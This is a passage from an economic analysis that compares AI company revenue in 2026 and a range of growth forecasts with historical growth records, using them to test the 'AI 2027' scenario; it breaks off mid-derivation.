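| Record | Previous best | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From $1bn or less to over $10bn in annual revenue | One year (Moderna, 2020–21) | Stands, since OpenAI (2023–25) and Anthropic (2024–26) took two years |
| One-year growth from above $10bn | ×2.3 (Gilead Sciences, 2014) | OpenAI on course to break it when 2026 ends |
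| From about $10bn to $100bn in annual revenue | Four or five years (ByteDance) | Stands until a company books $100bn in a year |
| Sixtyfold growth of an industry | Five years (US wartime aircraft) | Broken in under three years, measured by run rate |

OpenAI's revenue grew from $1 billion in 2023 to about $13 billion in 2025. Anthropic's grew from about $0.4 billion in 2024 to more than $10 billion in the first half of 2026. Both companies grew faster than Google, Uber and Cheniere, which took about three years to achieve similar growth, but Moderna did it in one year during the pandemic.

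The record for one-year growth depends on OpenAI's total revenue for 2026, which has to be estimated. OpenAI took in about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. If first-quarter revenue was between $5 billion and $6.7 billion, and the fourth quarter matches the current run rate, revenue for the year would be between $34 billion and $36 billion. That is 2.6 to 2.8 times 2025 revenue, compared with 2.3 times for Gilead.

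Anthropic will probably break the same record by a wider margin. In the twelve months to June 2026 it booked about $20 billion. If sales stay at October's level, it will book about $78 billion in the next twelve months, nearly four times as much. Sales would have to fall by more than half for Anthropic's multiple to be lower than Gilead's.

The step from $10 billion to $100 billion is harder to predict. If Anthropic's sales stay at October's level, its revenue will be $81 billion a year and ByteDance's record will stand. If sales grow about 2.5 percent a month from October onwards, revenue in 2027 will reach $100 billion, and Anthropic will have made the step in less than two years. Anthropic has been growing much faster than that, so the record looks likely to fall, but one month at a high run rate is not enough to break it.

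AI has grown faster than aircraft production, which set the industry record, but its growth does not yet show that it can become as large an industry. You and Bye put the combined run rate of the two companies at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. By the end of October 2026 it was about $131 billion, a 62-fold increase in under three years. Aircraft production took five years to grow that much. Aircraft makers, however, reached about 5 percent of the American economy in value added, while $131 billion is less than half of 1 percent of American GDP, even before subtracting the cost of inputs.

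### Correcting for how the companies count

Anthropic extrapolates most of its $81 billion from a 28-day window, so an unusually busy October or customers rushing to finish a project would inflate the figure. Annualising the whole third quarter gives $67.8 billion, a safer estimate of the size of the business over the summer. Even that is 7.5 times the run rate at the end of 2025, so the short window can't explain most of the growth.

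Anthropic may also lose some of this revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Without those customers, the run rate would be $75 billion to $77 billion.

The largest correction is for sales through cloud platforms. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI would count only its own share. The revenue path in *AI 2027* starts from OpenAI's accounts, so OpenAI's method is the right one for testing it.

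How much this changes depends on what Anthropic keeps from each platform sale. Suppose half of its revenue comes through the platforms. If it kept 80 cents of each dollar, its run rate under OpenAI's method would be 40.5 + 0.8 × 40.5, or about $73 billion. If it kept 20 cents, as Futurum Group estimates OpenAI does, the run rate would be about $49 billion. In that case the two companies are about the same size, and Anthropic never overtook OpenAI by a meaningful amount.

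Even after the correction removes most of its lead, the leader is slightly ahead of *AI 2027*, whose revenue path is at $46 billion at the end of October.

The correction affects growth much less. Even if the share of cloud sales had risen from 30 to 50 percent during 2026 and Anthropic kept only 20 cents of each dollar of those sales, its run rate would still have grown sevenfold under OpenAI's method.

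Part of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense. There is no direct measure of how much, but OpenAI's revenue shortfall gives a rough upper estimate. OpenAI's run rate in November was about 20 percent below its internal expectation, which implies that it expected $62.5 billion and fell short by $12.5 billion. If Anthropic had won all of that $12.5 billion, its run rate without those sales would still be $68.5 billion, or 7.6 times the figure at the end of 2025. The amount Anthropic took from OpenAI could be higher if OpenAI's expectation already allowed for losing customers.

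Adding the companies together avoids the problem. Their combined run rate grew by a factor of 4.4 in ten months, from $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $105 billion in August and about $131 billion at the end of October. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so spending on AI was clearly growing as well as moving between companies.

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much demand for their cloud services would exist without the investments. The arrangement mainly inflates Amazon's and Alphabet's sales. It inflates Anthropic's revenue only if they also buy Claude for their own use, or if cheap capital lets Anthropic sell below cost to customers who wouldn't pay full price.

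The accounts give some evidence against heavy selling below cost. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter against $5.6 billion in computing costs. In the last quarter of 2025, it had earned only 67 cents for each dollar of computing costs. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 also grew from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, though the five largest customers still accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the worst case, where all five were investors or were spending investors' money, the other three-quarters of the run rate would be about $61 billion.

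### Signs of slowing

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its run rate will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly. The slowdown appears to have already begun, based on the monthly figures.

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | Average growth per month | Yearly multiple at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $9bn to over $27bn | Over 44% | Over ×81 |
| April to July | Over $27bn to about $65bn | Up to about 25% | Up to about ×14 |
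| August and September | About $65bn to $71bn | About 4.5% | ×1.7 |
| October | $71bn to $81bn | 14% | ×4.9 |

Growth was slow in August and September by the company's earlier standards, and much faster in October. It isn't clear which is closer to the new trend. Growth averaged about 7.6 percent a month over the three months, which would multiply the run rate by 2.4 in a year. That is slower than OpenBrain's growth of just over threefold a year, but it starts from a higher level.

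OpenAI's slowdown is sharper, since its run rate didn't grow in October and November. According to Forlini, the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model is at least partly to blame, and Google and others are competing harder. OpenAI replied that its advertising business is growing quickly and that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. The two flat months followed a quarter of nearly 50 percent growth and could be a pause between products, but OpenAI had planned to grow during them.

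You and Bye offer a reason to expect slower growth. OpenAI's run rate grew more than tenfold in 2023, when ChatGPT turned a niche product into a popular one, then about threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have caused a similar one-off jump, and growth would slow as most programmers who want an agent get one. If so, the next jump has to come from something else, such as AI that can run large projects or do office work outside programming. A forecaster who extends the growth of early 2026 in effect assumes that another such product will arrive before demand for coding agents runs out.

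Reaching the remaining targets, however, requires much slower growth than in early 2026. FutureSearch described the leader having a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027. Anthropic would reach that by growing only 2.7 percent a month from October, so the forecast is now likely to come true. OpenAI would need to grow more than 10 percent a month from the end of November, which would require a strong recovery.

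OpenBrain's revenue for the whole of 2027 is between $106 billion and $140 billion. Anthropic would reach the bottom of that range by growing about 3 percent a month and the top by growing about 6.4 percent. Its pace since July is fast enough to reach the top, but its pace in August and September would give about $119 billion.

OpenAI's long-range plans also look less extreme than when it made them. Growing from $13 billion in revenue in 2025 to more than $280 billion in 2030 takes an average of 85 percent a year. Reaching that target from about $35 billion in 2026 takes an eightfold increase in four years, or 68 percent a year. Nvidia's revenue grew eightfold in three years from a slightly smaller base, so the plan now has a precedent, which it lacked before. Nvidia's growth, however, came largely from AI companies' spending. Burnham's doubt about OpenAI reaching $100 billion in 2028 is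 still unresolved. That would take growth of about 69 percent a year from 2026, after a year in which OpenAI's revenue grew by at least 160 percent and then stalled.

Anthropic has made spending commitments that only make sense if it keeps growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages about $106 billion a year, more than the company's $81 billion run rate in October. Tully counts $630 billion in computing deals, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel, so it couldn't simply shrink if it misjudged demand.

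So far investors have been willing to cover the risk, contrary to what the critic of *AI 2027* expected. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and another $81.3 billion when it went public in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source who spoke to Fortune. But it expects to burn through $45 billion this year, and it is struggling to complete a new $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". Investors may still become unwilling to cover the risk, only later than the critic expected.

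### Revenue was ahead while other predictions fell behind

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, it estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion, but overall progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

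The overall score depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, where the scenario had done well, so the group averaged within each category before averaging the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The score for revenue is higher than all of these overall scores.

Some of the misses were about technology. In the scenario, the best AI solved 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best actual model solved 74.5 percent, only 2.5 points above the starting level. The leading company's lead was also smaller than in the scenario, at most about two months instead of three to nine.

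The most important shortfall is in how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speedup leads to superintelligence in the scenario. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Early that year, the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding output. The AI Futures Project thinks this implies a much smaller effect on research overall, since researchers also have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Its own estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was no higher than what it had originally assumed for the start of that year. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the low score came mostly from lowering the estimate of the starting level, and less from slow progress since.

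In a survey about 2025, other forecasters overestimated AI capabilities but underestimated revenue. They expected a score of 88 percent on the same programming test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81 percent. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies was about twice what they expected. Customers were evidently willing to pay a lot for AI that was less capable than forecasters had expected.

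The *AI 2027* team had defended $140 billion as reasonable if AI became as capable as in the story, while the critic thought that even AI that capable would sell more slowly. By early 2026, AI capabilities were behind the story's schedule and revenue was ahead of it, so both sides seem to have underestimated how much money a given level of capability would bring in. Because revenue can be high without the scenario's capabilities, revenue being on schedule doesn't imply that automated AI research is on schedule too.

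People can also agree about a measure but disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about benchmarks. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far off if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Revenue is open to the same disagreement, because customers will pay for a coding agent that saves programmers time whether or not it can do original research.

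The gap may have changed since February. The grader on Second Thoughts later wrote that revenue was even further ahead of the scenario than when the group graded it. Valuations have been catching up with the scenario. Bankers expected Anthropic to go public at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might still have to issue, and by early December its shares had risen 45 percent from the offer price. If the bankers were right, the company is worth around $2.2 trillion, not far from the $2.5 trillion OpenBrain reaches in 2026.

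Nobody involved claims to have predicted the revenue of 2026. When a reader asked in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) what the two companies' run rates would be at the end of the year, the *AI 2027* forecasters had no confident answer. Anthropic's run rate had been growing about tenfold a year, and extending that trend gives $90 billion for the end of 2026. Anthropic would reach that figure if its run rate grew a little over 5 percent a month in November and December.

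## Testing the growth of the whole economy

In 2026 AI revenue was higher than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but the American economy grew at an ordinary pace. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that growth rose to an annual rate of 3.4 percent from July to September, from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter. The economy has often grown faster than that without AI. Following a single payment to an AI company through the national accounts helps explain how AI revenue can grow so quickly while the economy does not.

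### From AI revenue to GDP

Suppose a law firm bills its clients $100 and pays $60 of that to staff whose work an AI model can do. It dismisses them and pays an AI company $20 instead. The clients still pay $100, so the firm's profit rises by $40. GDP stays the same because the AI company's $20 replaces wages that were already counted in it.

If the dismissed staff find new jobs at the same pay, they add $60 of output elsewhere. If the AI company and its data centres are abroad, its $20 counts towards another country's GDP.

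| | AI produced at home | AI imported |
|---|---|---|
| GDP before the switch | $100 | $100 |
| GDP after, staff unemployed | $100 | $80 |
| GDP after, staff in new jobs at the same pay | $160 | $140 |

The same $20 of AI revenue can therefore accompany anything from a $20 fall in GDP to a $60 rise, so revenue is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what AI adds to GDP. The gains would be smaller if the AI company drew workers or electricity away from other uses.

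Adding the revenue of cloud and power suppliers would count the same dollars more than once, as with the baker's flour. Most of the benefit may also be recorded outside the AI industry. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that AI's contribution may be spread across the industries that buy it as an input. In the example, the $40 of extra profit appears in legal services.

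Imports also affect how much AI investment adds to a country's GDP. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so American GDP doesn't change, but Taiwan's rises. An investment boom that relies on foreign chips can raise world output while adding little to American output.

GDP also leaves out any value users receive beyond the price they pay. Someone who would have paid $500 a year for a chatbot but subscribes for $240 adds $240 to consumer spending. If she uses a free version, she adds nothing directly.

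You and Bye put AI revenue at one-thousandth of world output, based on an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world output in about six years. They call this "not really a reasonable forecast" and use it to argue only that either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy. With world output at $120 trillion, the share is closer to one six-hundredth, but at that growth rate the correction would bring the date forward by less than six months.

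Even this extrapolation would take a while to show up in world growth. If every dollar of new AI revenue were new value added and everything else grew by 3 percent a year, world output would grow by 3.3 percent in the first year, 4.0 in the second, 5.8 in the third and 10.8 in the fourth. The world record for a single year is between 6 and 7 percent, so growth would not break it until the fourth year, after AI revenue had grown 27-fold in the first three.

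### How quickly a small sector lifts the total

The general rule is that

total growth = s × (growth of the sector) + (1 − s) × (growth of the rest)

where s is the sector's share of the economy at the start of the year. Take a sector that starts at 1 percent and doubles every year, like the special economic zones in *AI 2027*, while the rest grows by 2 percent.

| Year | Sector's share at the start | Total growth |
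|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 36.5% | 37.7% |

Only the sector's size changes between the first year and the seventh. Total GDP growth looks ordinary at first, roughly equals the American peacetime record of 9 percent in the fourth year, and exceeds any rate recorded in East Asia by the sixth. Ordinary GDP growth today is therefore weak evidence against a boom a few years from now.

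The example assumes that the sector's prices don't change relative to other prices. That is doubtful for a sector whose output doubles every year, because buyers usually value extra units less than the ones they already have. If the sector's relative prices fell 30 percent a year, spending on it would grow 40 percent a year instead of 100, and total growth wouldn't pass 10 percent until the ninth year. If its relative prices halved every year, spending on it wouldn't grow, and total growth would stay below 3 percent indefinitely.

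Hardware prices are currently moving the other way. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. He also notes that AI projects are taking construction workers and chips from other businesses, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. This is a problem for the example's other assumption, that the rest of the economy carries on as before. If the rest of the economy shrank by 1 percent a year, total growth in the example would be zero in the first year but still 13.5 percent by the fifth, so this kind of crowding out delays the boom more than it prevents it.

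### Forecasts that count tasks

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen published forecasts of how much AI will boost annual growth. The largest boost is more than 400 times the smallest.

The smallest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplies a few numbers together. He assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy, and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each, and labour is a little under 60 percent of total costs, so productivity rises by

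0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 percent

over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, uses nearly the same multiplication but reaches very different results. Its three scenarios run to 2030 and differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. The table converts the paper's productivity gains into cost savings to make them comparable with Acemoglu's.

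| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Cost saved per task | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Modest, by 2030 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Substantial, by 2030 | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% |
| Extreme, by 2030 | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% |

Acemoglu's estimate is almost the same as the modest scenario but covers a longer period. The extreme scenario involves more than six times as many tasks and twice the saving on each. Anyone who finds 13.4 percent absurd must think at least one of the three inputs is too high. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those. In the extreme scenario, the share of all tasks for which people use AI rises from about 1.4 percent to 30 percent in three and a half years.

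GDP rises more than productivity because companies respond by investing. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, and GDP is 32 percent larger, even though nearly 12 percent of workers are unemployed. GDP growth in 2030 is 2.4 percent in the modest scenario, 5.4 percent in the substantial one and 15.4 percent in the extreme one. These are logarithmic rates, so 15.4 percent is equivalent to an ordinary annual growth rate of 16.6 percent.

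The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and used the answers as inputs to the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario, though only 3,259 of them answered every question the calculation needed.

The model includes no advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Its 15.4 percent growth rate is for one year in which AI is spreading through office work. That is not a reason to expect the same growth a decade later, when most of that work might already be automated.

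### Forecasts from investment

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate how much more productive AI equipment must have become to make companies' current investment worthwhile. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Their investment from 2024 through 2027 will total $2,452 billion, counting forecasts for 2026 and the paper's own estimates for 2027.

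If the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, investing $155 billion a year maintains a stock of $620 billion. In the model, the stock that companies want rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity multiplies by x, they have to enlarge the stock and also replace what wears out, so

2,452 = 620(x − 1) + 0.25 × 620 + 3 × 0.25 × 620x

which gives x ≈ 2.7. The first term is the expansion, the second is replacement in the first year, and the third is replacement of the larger stock over the next three.

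Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. With no further jumps, AI adds 5 percent to GDP by 2030, and its share of output rises from 3 percent to 8 percent. With one more jump, AI adds 20 percent to GDP and its share reaches 19 percent. With two more, which they call the singularity scenario, AI adds 58 percent and its share reaches 39 percent.

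They give the yearly contribution in the singularity scenario as 8.3 points, which is 58.2 divided by seven. The compound rate is 6.8 percent a year, or about 9 percent with ordinary growth of 2 percent added. But a seven-year average doesn't show when the growth happens. If GDP were 5 percent higher by the end of 2028 and 58 percent higher by the end of 2030, AI alone would be adding over 22 percent a year in those last two years.

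The calculation depends on managers being right about how much AI investment is justified. The paper acknowledges that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds for customers that only one of them can win. The calculation also adds AI output to other output at fixed prices, the same assumption that makes the doubling sector take over so quickly. If AI output became cheaper as it became plentiful, the 58 percent figure would be lower. The estimate could also be too low, since cautious managers may be investing less than the technology justifies.

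Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has the fastest growth of the forecasts Cunningham collected. In the model, investment buys computing power and research, computing power determines which tasks AI can automate, and automation raises output, some of which goes back into AI. With the default settings, world output is growing 30 percent a year by 2035, according to Cunningham. Growth reaches 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

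In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses investment to maximise people's consumption over time, and in the basic version the planner knows in advance how well AI will work. The best AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output, whereas the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's paper invested $381 billion. The 30 percent is therefore closer to what might be possible if the world committed fully to AI than to a forecast of what investors will do. Cunningham quotes *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he doesn't personally predict 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

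### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists and other groups to forecast economic growth. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI by 2030 outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their median growth forecast, without assuming any scenario, was 2.5 percent a year. The table shows the growth each group expected in the late 2040s if the rapid scenario happened.

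| Group | Median growth, 2045–49 | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters, chosen for past accuracy | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

For comparison, the American economy grew by 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. The population was growing faster then, so the same total growth would now mean a larger rise in output per person.

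The median economist thinks such powerful AI would have surprisingly little effect on the economy. The most common explanation was that companies take decades to adopt new technology, and the scenario specifies only what AI can do, not how much people use it. Economists disagreed about growth mainly because they had different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

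The institute contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 are in the final sample, 69 of them economists. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers for experience and continent, but that can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among people willing to spend about eight hours on a survey. They also capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, although some AI experts had forecast growth well above that, so the pooled results can't show how much probability anyone put on 30 percent growth.

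Consultancies expect even less change. In the main forecast of *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, an Oxford Economics study, Santaniello and Moroz (2026) expect world growth to average 2.4 percent a year in the 2030s. They expect almost 3 percent if companies adopt AI quickly and 2.2 percent if AI disappoints.

### Comparison with the records

The table compares each claim with two growth records over the same number of years. The frontier column uses the American record since 1949 (9 percent over one year, 6 percent a year over five and 5 percent a year over ten), or the record for the world economy if the claim is about the world. The last column uses the fastest East Asian growth for the same lengths of time (15.0, 13.3 and 11.6 percent a year). A factor below 1 means the claimed growth is slower than the record.

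| Scenario or forecast | Growth per year | Period | Times frontier record | Times East Asian record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists, rapid AI | 3.5% | Five years | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Santaniello and Moroz, fast adoption | 3% (world) | Ten years | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.5% | One year | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Citrini Research, before the crash | 2% to 7% | One year | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
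| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts, rapid AI | 5.3% | Five years | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| RAND, AI agents, if growth is otherwise 2% | 5.8% | Twenty years | 1.2 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Wachter and Wachter, singularity | 9% | Seven years | 1.5 to 1.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Elon Musk, economy doubles in five or six years | 12% to 15% | Five to six years | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 16.6% | One year | 1.8 | 1.1 |
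| Amodei's century in a decade, per person | 22% | Ten years | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| *GATE*, default settings | 30% (world) | One year | 4.3 to 5 | 2.0 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, 2029 | 35% or more | One year | 3.9 or more | 2.3 or more |
| *Situational Awareness*, after superintelligence | 30% to 300% | One year | 3.3 to 33 | 2 to 20 |
| *AI 2027*, appendix | 200% | One year | 22 | 13 |

The table gives a range where a period falls between two records. Amodei's row uses records for output per person, which are 3.9 percent a year in the United States after 1961 and 9.0 percent in Japan from 1959 to 1970. Musk's May 2026 forecast comes from Wachter and Wachter.

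The growth rates in the first five rows do not exceed the frontier record. The figures from RAND and the seven-year average from Wachter and Wachter exceed the frontier record but not the East Asian one. For those to come true, a rich country would have to grow as fast as poorer countries have when they could copy foreign technology. Musk's forecast ranges from below the East Asian record to above it.

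The last five rows and the extreme Anthropic Institute scenario exceed both records. Korinek and colleagues describe growth of 15.4 percent as unprecedented. That is right for peacetime, but the American economy grew by 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943. The race ending's 35 percent is almost twice the wartime peak. Growth that fast has happened only in very small economies, such as Guyana after it found oil. The appendix's rate of 200 percent exceeds even Equatorial Guinea's 150 percent.

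A one-year comparison also understates how far the fastest scenarios exceed the record. Growth of 30 percent a year for ten years would be 2.6 times the East Asian record for that period, rather than twice the record as in the one-year comparison.

### What AI has added to growth so far

The national accounts do not list AI separately, so estimates of its contribution to growth depend on which spending they include and whether they subtract imports. As a result, estimates for 2025 varied widely. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information equipment and software. The chief economist of Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution for the year at "basically zero".

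Estimates for 2026 are somewhat closer together.

- **First quarter:** Soto and colleagues, who work at the Federal Reserve, estimate that AI added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 percent, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts had already taken off 0.45 points.
- **Second quarter:** Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributes 50 percent of growth over the previous year to technology investment, or 44 percent with a narrower definition. Neither figure subtracts imports.
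- **Third quarter:** Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. But imports of computers and chips took off about as much growth as investment in computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

The third-quarter comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more American labour, so the full contribution was probably above zero. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports the highest estimate, by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. The recent estimates given in percentage points range from about zero to 1.3. None includes indirect effects, such as people spending more because their AI shares have risen, which Baker thinks drove much of the growth in consumption.

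All of these figures measure the building of AI, but the scenarios are mostly about its use, for which the evidence is limited. Soto and colleagues find that output per hour has grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, such as finance and information. But the trends have been fairly steady over time, so the gap may have nothing to do with AI. Experiments find that individual workers finish tasks faster with AI, but a programmer who writes code sooner may still have to wait for someone to approve it.

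AI investment alone can't produce explosive growth for long, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. In Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five companies' investment rises by $374 billion in 2026 and by $335 billion in 2027. Their total investment is 44 percent higher in 2027 than in 2026, but it adds less to growth because the increase is smaller. To add 10 points to American growth every year, AI investment would have to rise by more than $3 trillion a year, all of it spent on American-made goods. Growth in the scenarios therefore depends on AI raising output in the businesses that use it, or running factories that build more factories.

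### What GDP would miss

If AI started to transform production, GDP might record only part of the change. One reason is the choice of price weights, which made a large difference over a single year in the earlier example of cheap computing. American statisticians update the weights every year and chain the yearly growth rates together, so over a decade a product that keeps getting cheaper counts for less and less.

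Take a sector that starts at 1 percent of the economy. Its output doubles every year for ten years while its price halves, and everything else grows by 2 percent at steady prices. The same physical output gives three growth rates:

| Prices used to value output | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|
| First year's prices | 27.6% |
| Chained, with weights updated yearly | 2.7% |
| Last year's prices | 2.1% |

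Valued at the first year's prices, this economy grows at close to 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth. Official GDP, which is chained, would show unremarkable growth over the decade. The chained figure is reasonable, since people with a thousand times as much computing would value the last unit less than the first. But two forecasters could agree on everything AI will produce and still disagree about whether growth will be explosive, so a forecast should specify which measure it uses.

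Chaining works only if statisticians know the prices, which they don't for many services. They often infer output from revenue, and Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort the result. Suppose a translation agency adopts AI, cuts its price per document from $100 to $10 and translates five times as many. Its revenue falls by half. Statisticians with an accurate price index would record five times the output, but if they used an index for services in general, which rose by 3 percent, they would record a fall of just over 50 percent.

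New products cause a similar error. If someone who used to pay an adviser $300 now gets equally good advice from a $20 chatbot, the price of that advice has fallen 93 percent. Statisticians usually can't match the two products, so they record $280 less spending on advice and no fall in its price. Some low forecasts also omit such gains. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, but Cunningham notes that this leaves out better quality and new products.

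Most work that households do for themselves is also outside GDP, and Korinek and colleagues exclude AI's help with this work from their scenarios. If a family bought a robot to cook and clean, GDP would include the purchase of the robot but not the cooking and cleaning it did. If the robot replaced a paid cleaner, GDP could fall in the years after the purchase while the family lived better.

GDP can also overstate a boom, because it includes equipment that only replaces what has worn out. In Wachter and Wachter's mildest scenario, AI companies spend $441 billion a year to keep their stock of equipment constant, up from $155 billion before the boom. The extra $286 billion is about 1 percent of GDP, so nearly a fifth of that scenario's 5 percent gain would go to replacing old chips.

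How much the gaps matter depends on what AI produces. Cheap advice, translation and software could improve people's lives a great deal while adding little to measured GDP. The robot economy in *AI 2027* would be much easier to detect, because it would also raise electricity use, metal production and factory floor area, which statisticians can measure without choosing a price index.

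## Asking whether past limits on growth would still apply

Several scenarios require growth far above the fastest national growth on record. How surprising that is depends on what limited growth in the record cases and whether AI would change those limits.

### What slowed earlier booms

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains diminishing returns to capital with the example of giving away more and more laptops around the world. People get more done at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra ones. In a standard model where capital accounts for 30 percent of production, doubling the machinery without adding workers multiplies output by 2^0.3, a 23 percent increase. The next doubling also adds 23 percent but costs twice as much.

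More workers would solve the problem, but an economy can't produce them on demand. Davidson argues that in a sense it once could, because more output meant more food and therefore more people. But from about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they got richer, and extra output raised incomes instead of population.

The later booms also had limits. East Asian countries gradually ran short of foreign technology to copy and farm workers to move into factories, and the American war economy ran short of unemployed people to hire.

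If AI could do any job, the supply of labour would no longer limit growth, because factories could make more AI. Diminishing returns would also weaken, since each extra laptop would come with an AI worker. But the leading economy would still have no foreign technology to copy, so AI would also have to invent new technology.

Inventing gets harder as the easy ideas run out. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses US estimates which imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 2^0.32, or about 25 percent. If machines can replace workers, doubling the machines doubles output without better technology, and doubling research as well makes output 2.5 times as large. Because output has grown more than the inputs, the economy can reinvest more relative to its size, and growth keeps speeding up. If capital and research double but labor does not,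 output rises to only 1.23 × 1.25, or about 1.54, times its original level, and growth fades unless the population grows.

Scarce land or minerals would weaken this feedback, but growth in the same model still speeds up as long as doubling the machines raises output by at least 60 percent.

### How quickly a fully automated economy could double

Full automation could raise growth even without new inventions. Suppose machines do all the work, and output is Y = AK, where K is the value of all capital and A is the yearly output from each dollar of it. The economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by sAK − dK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

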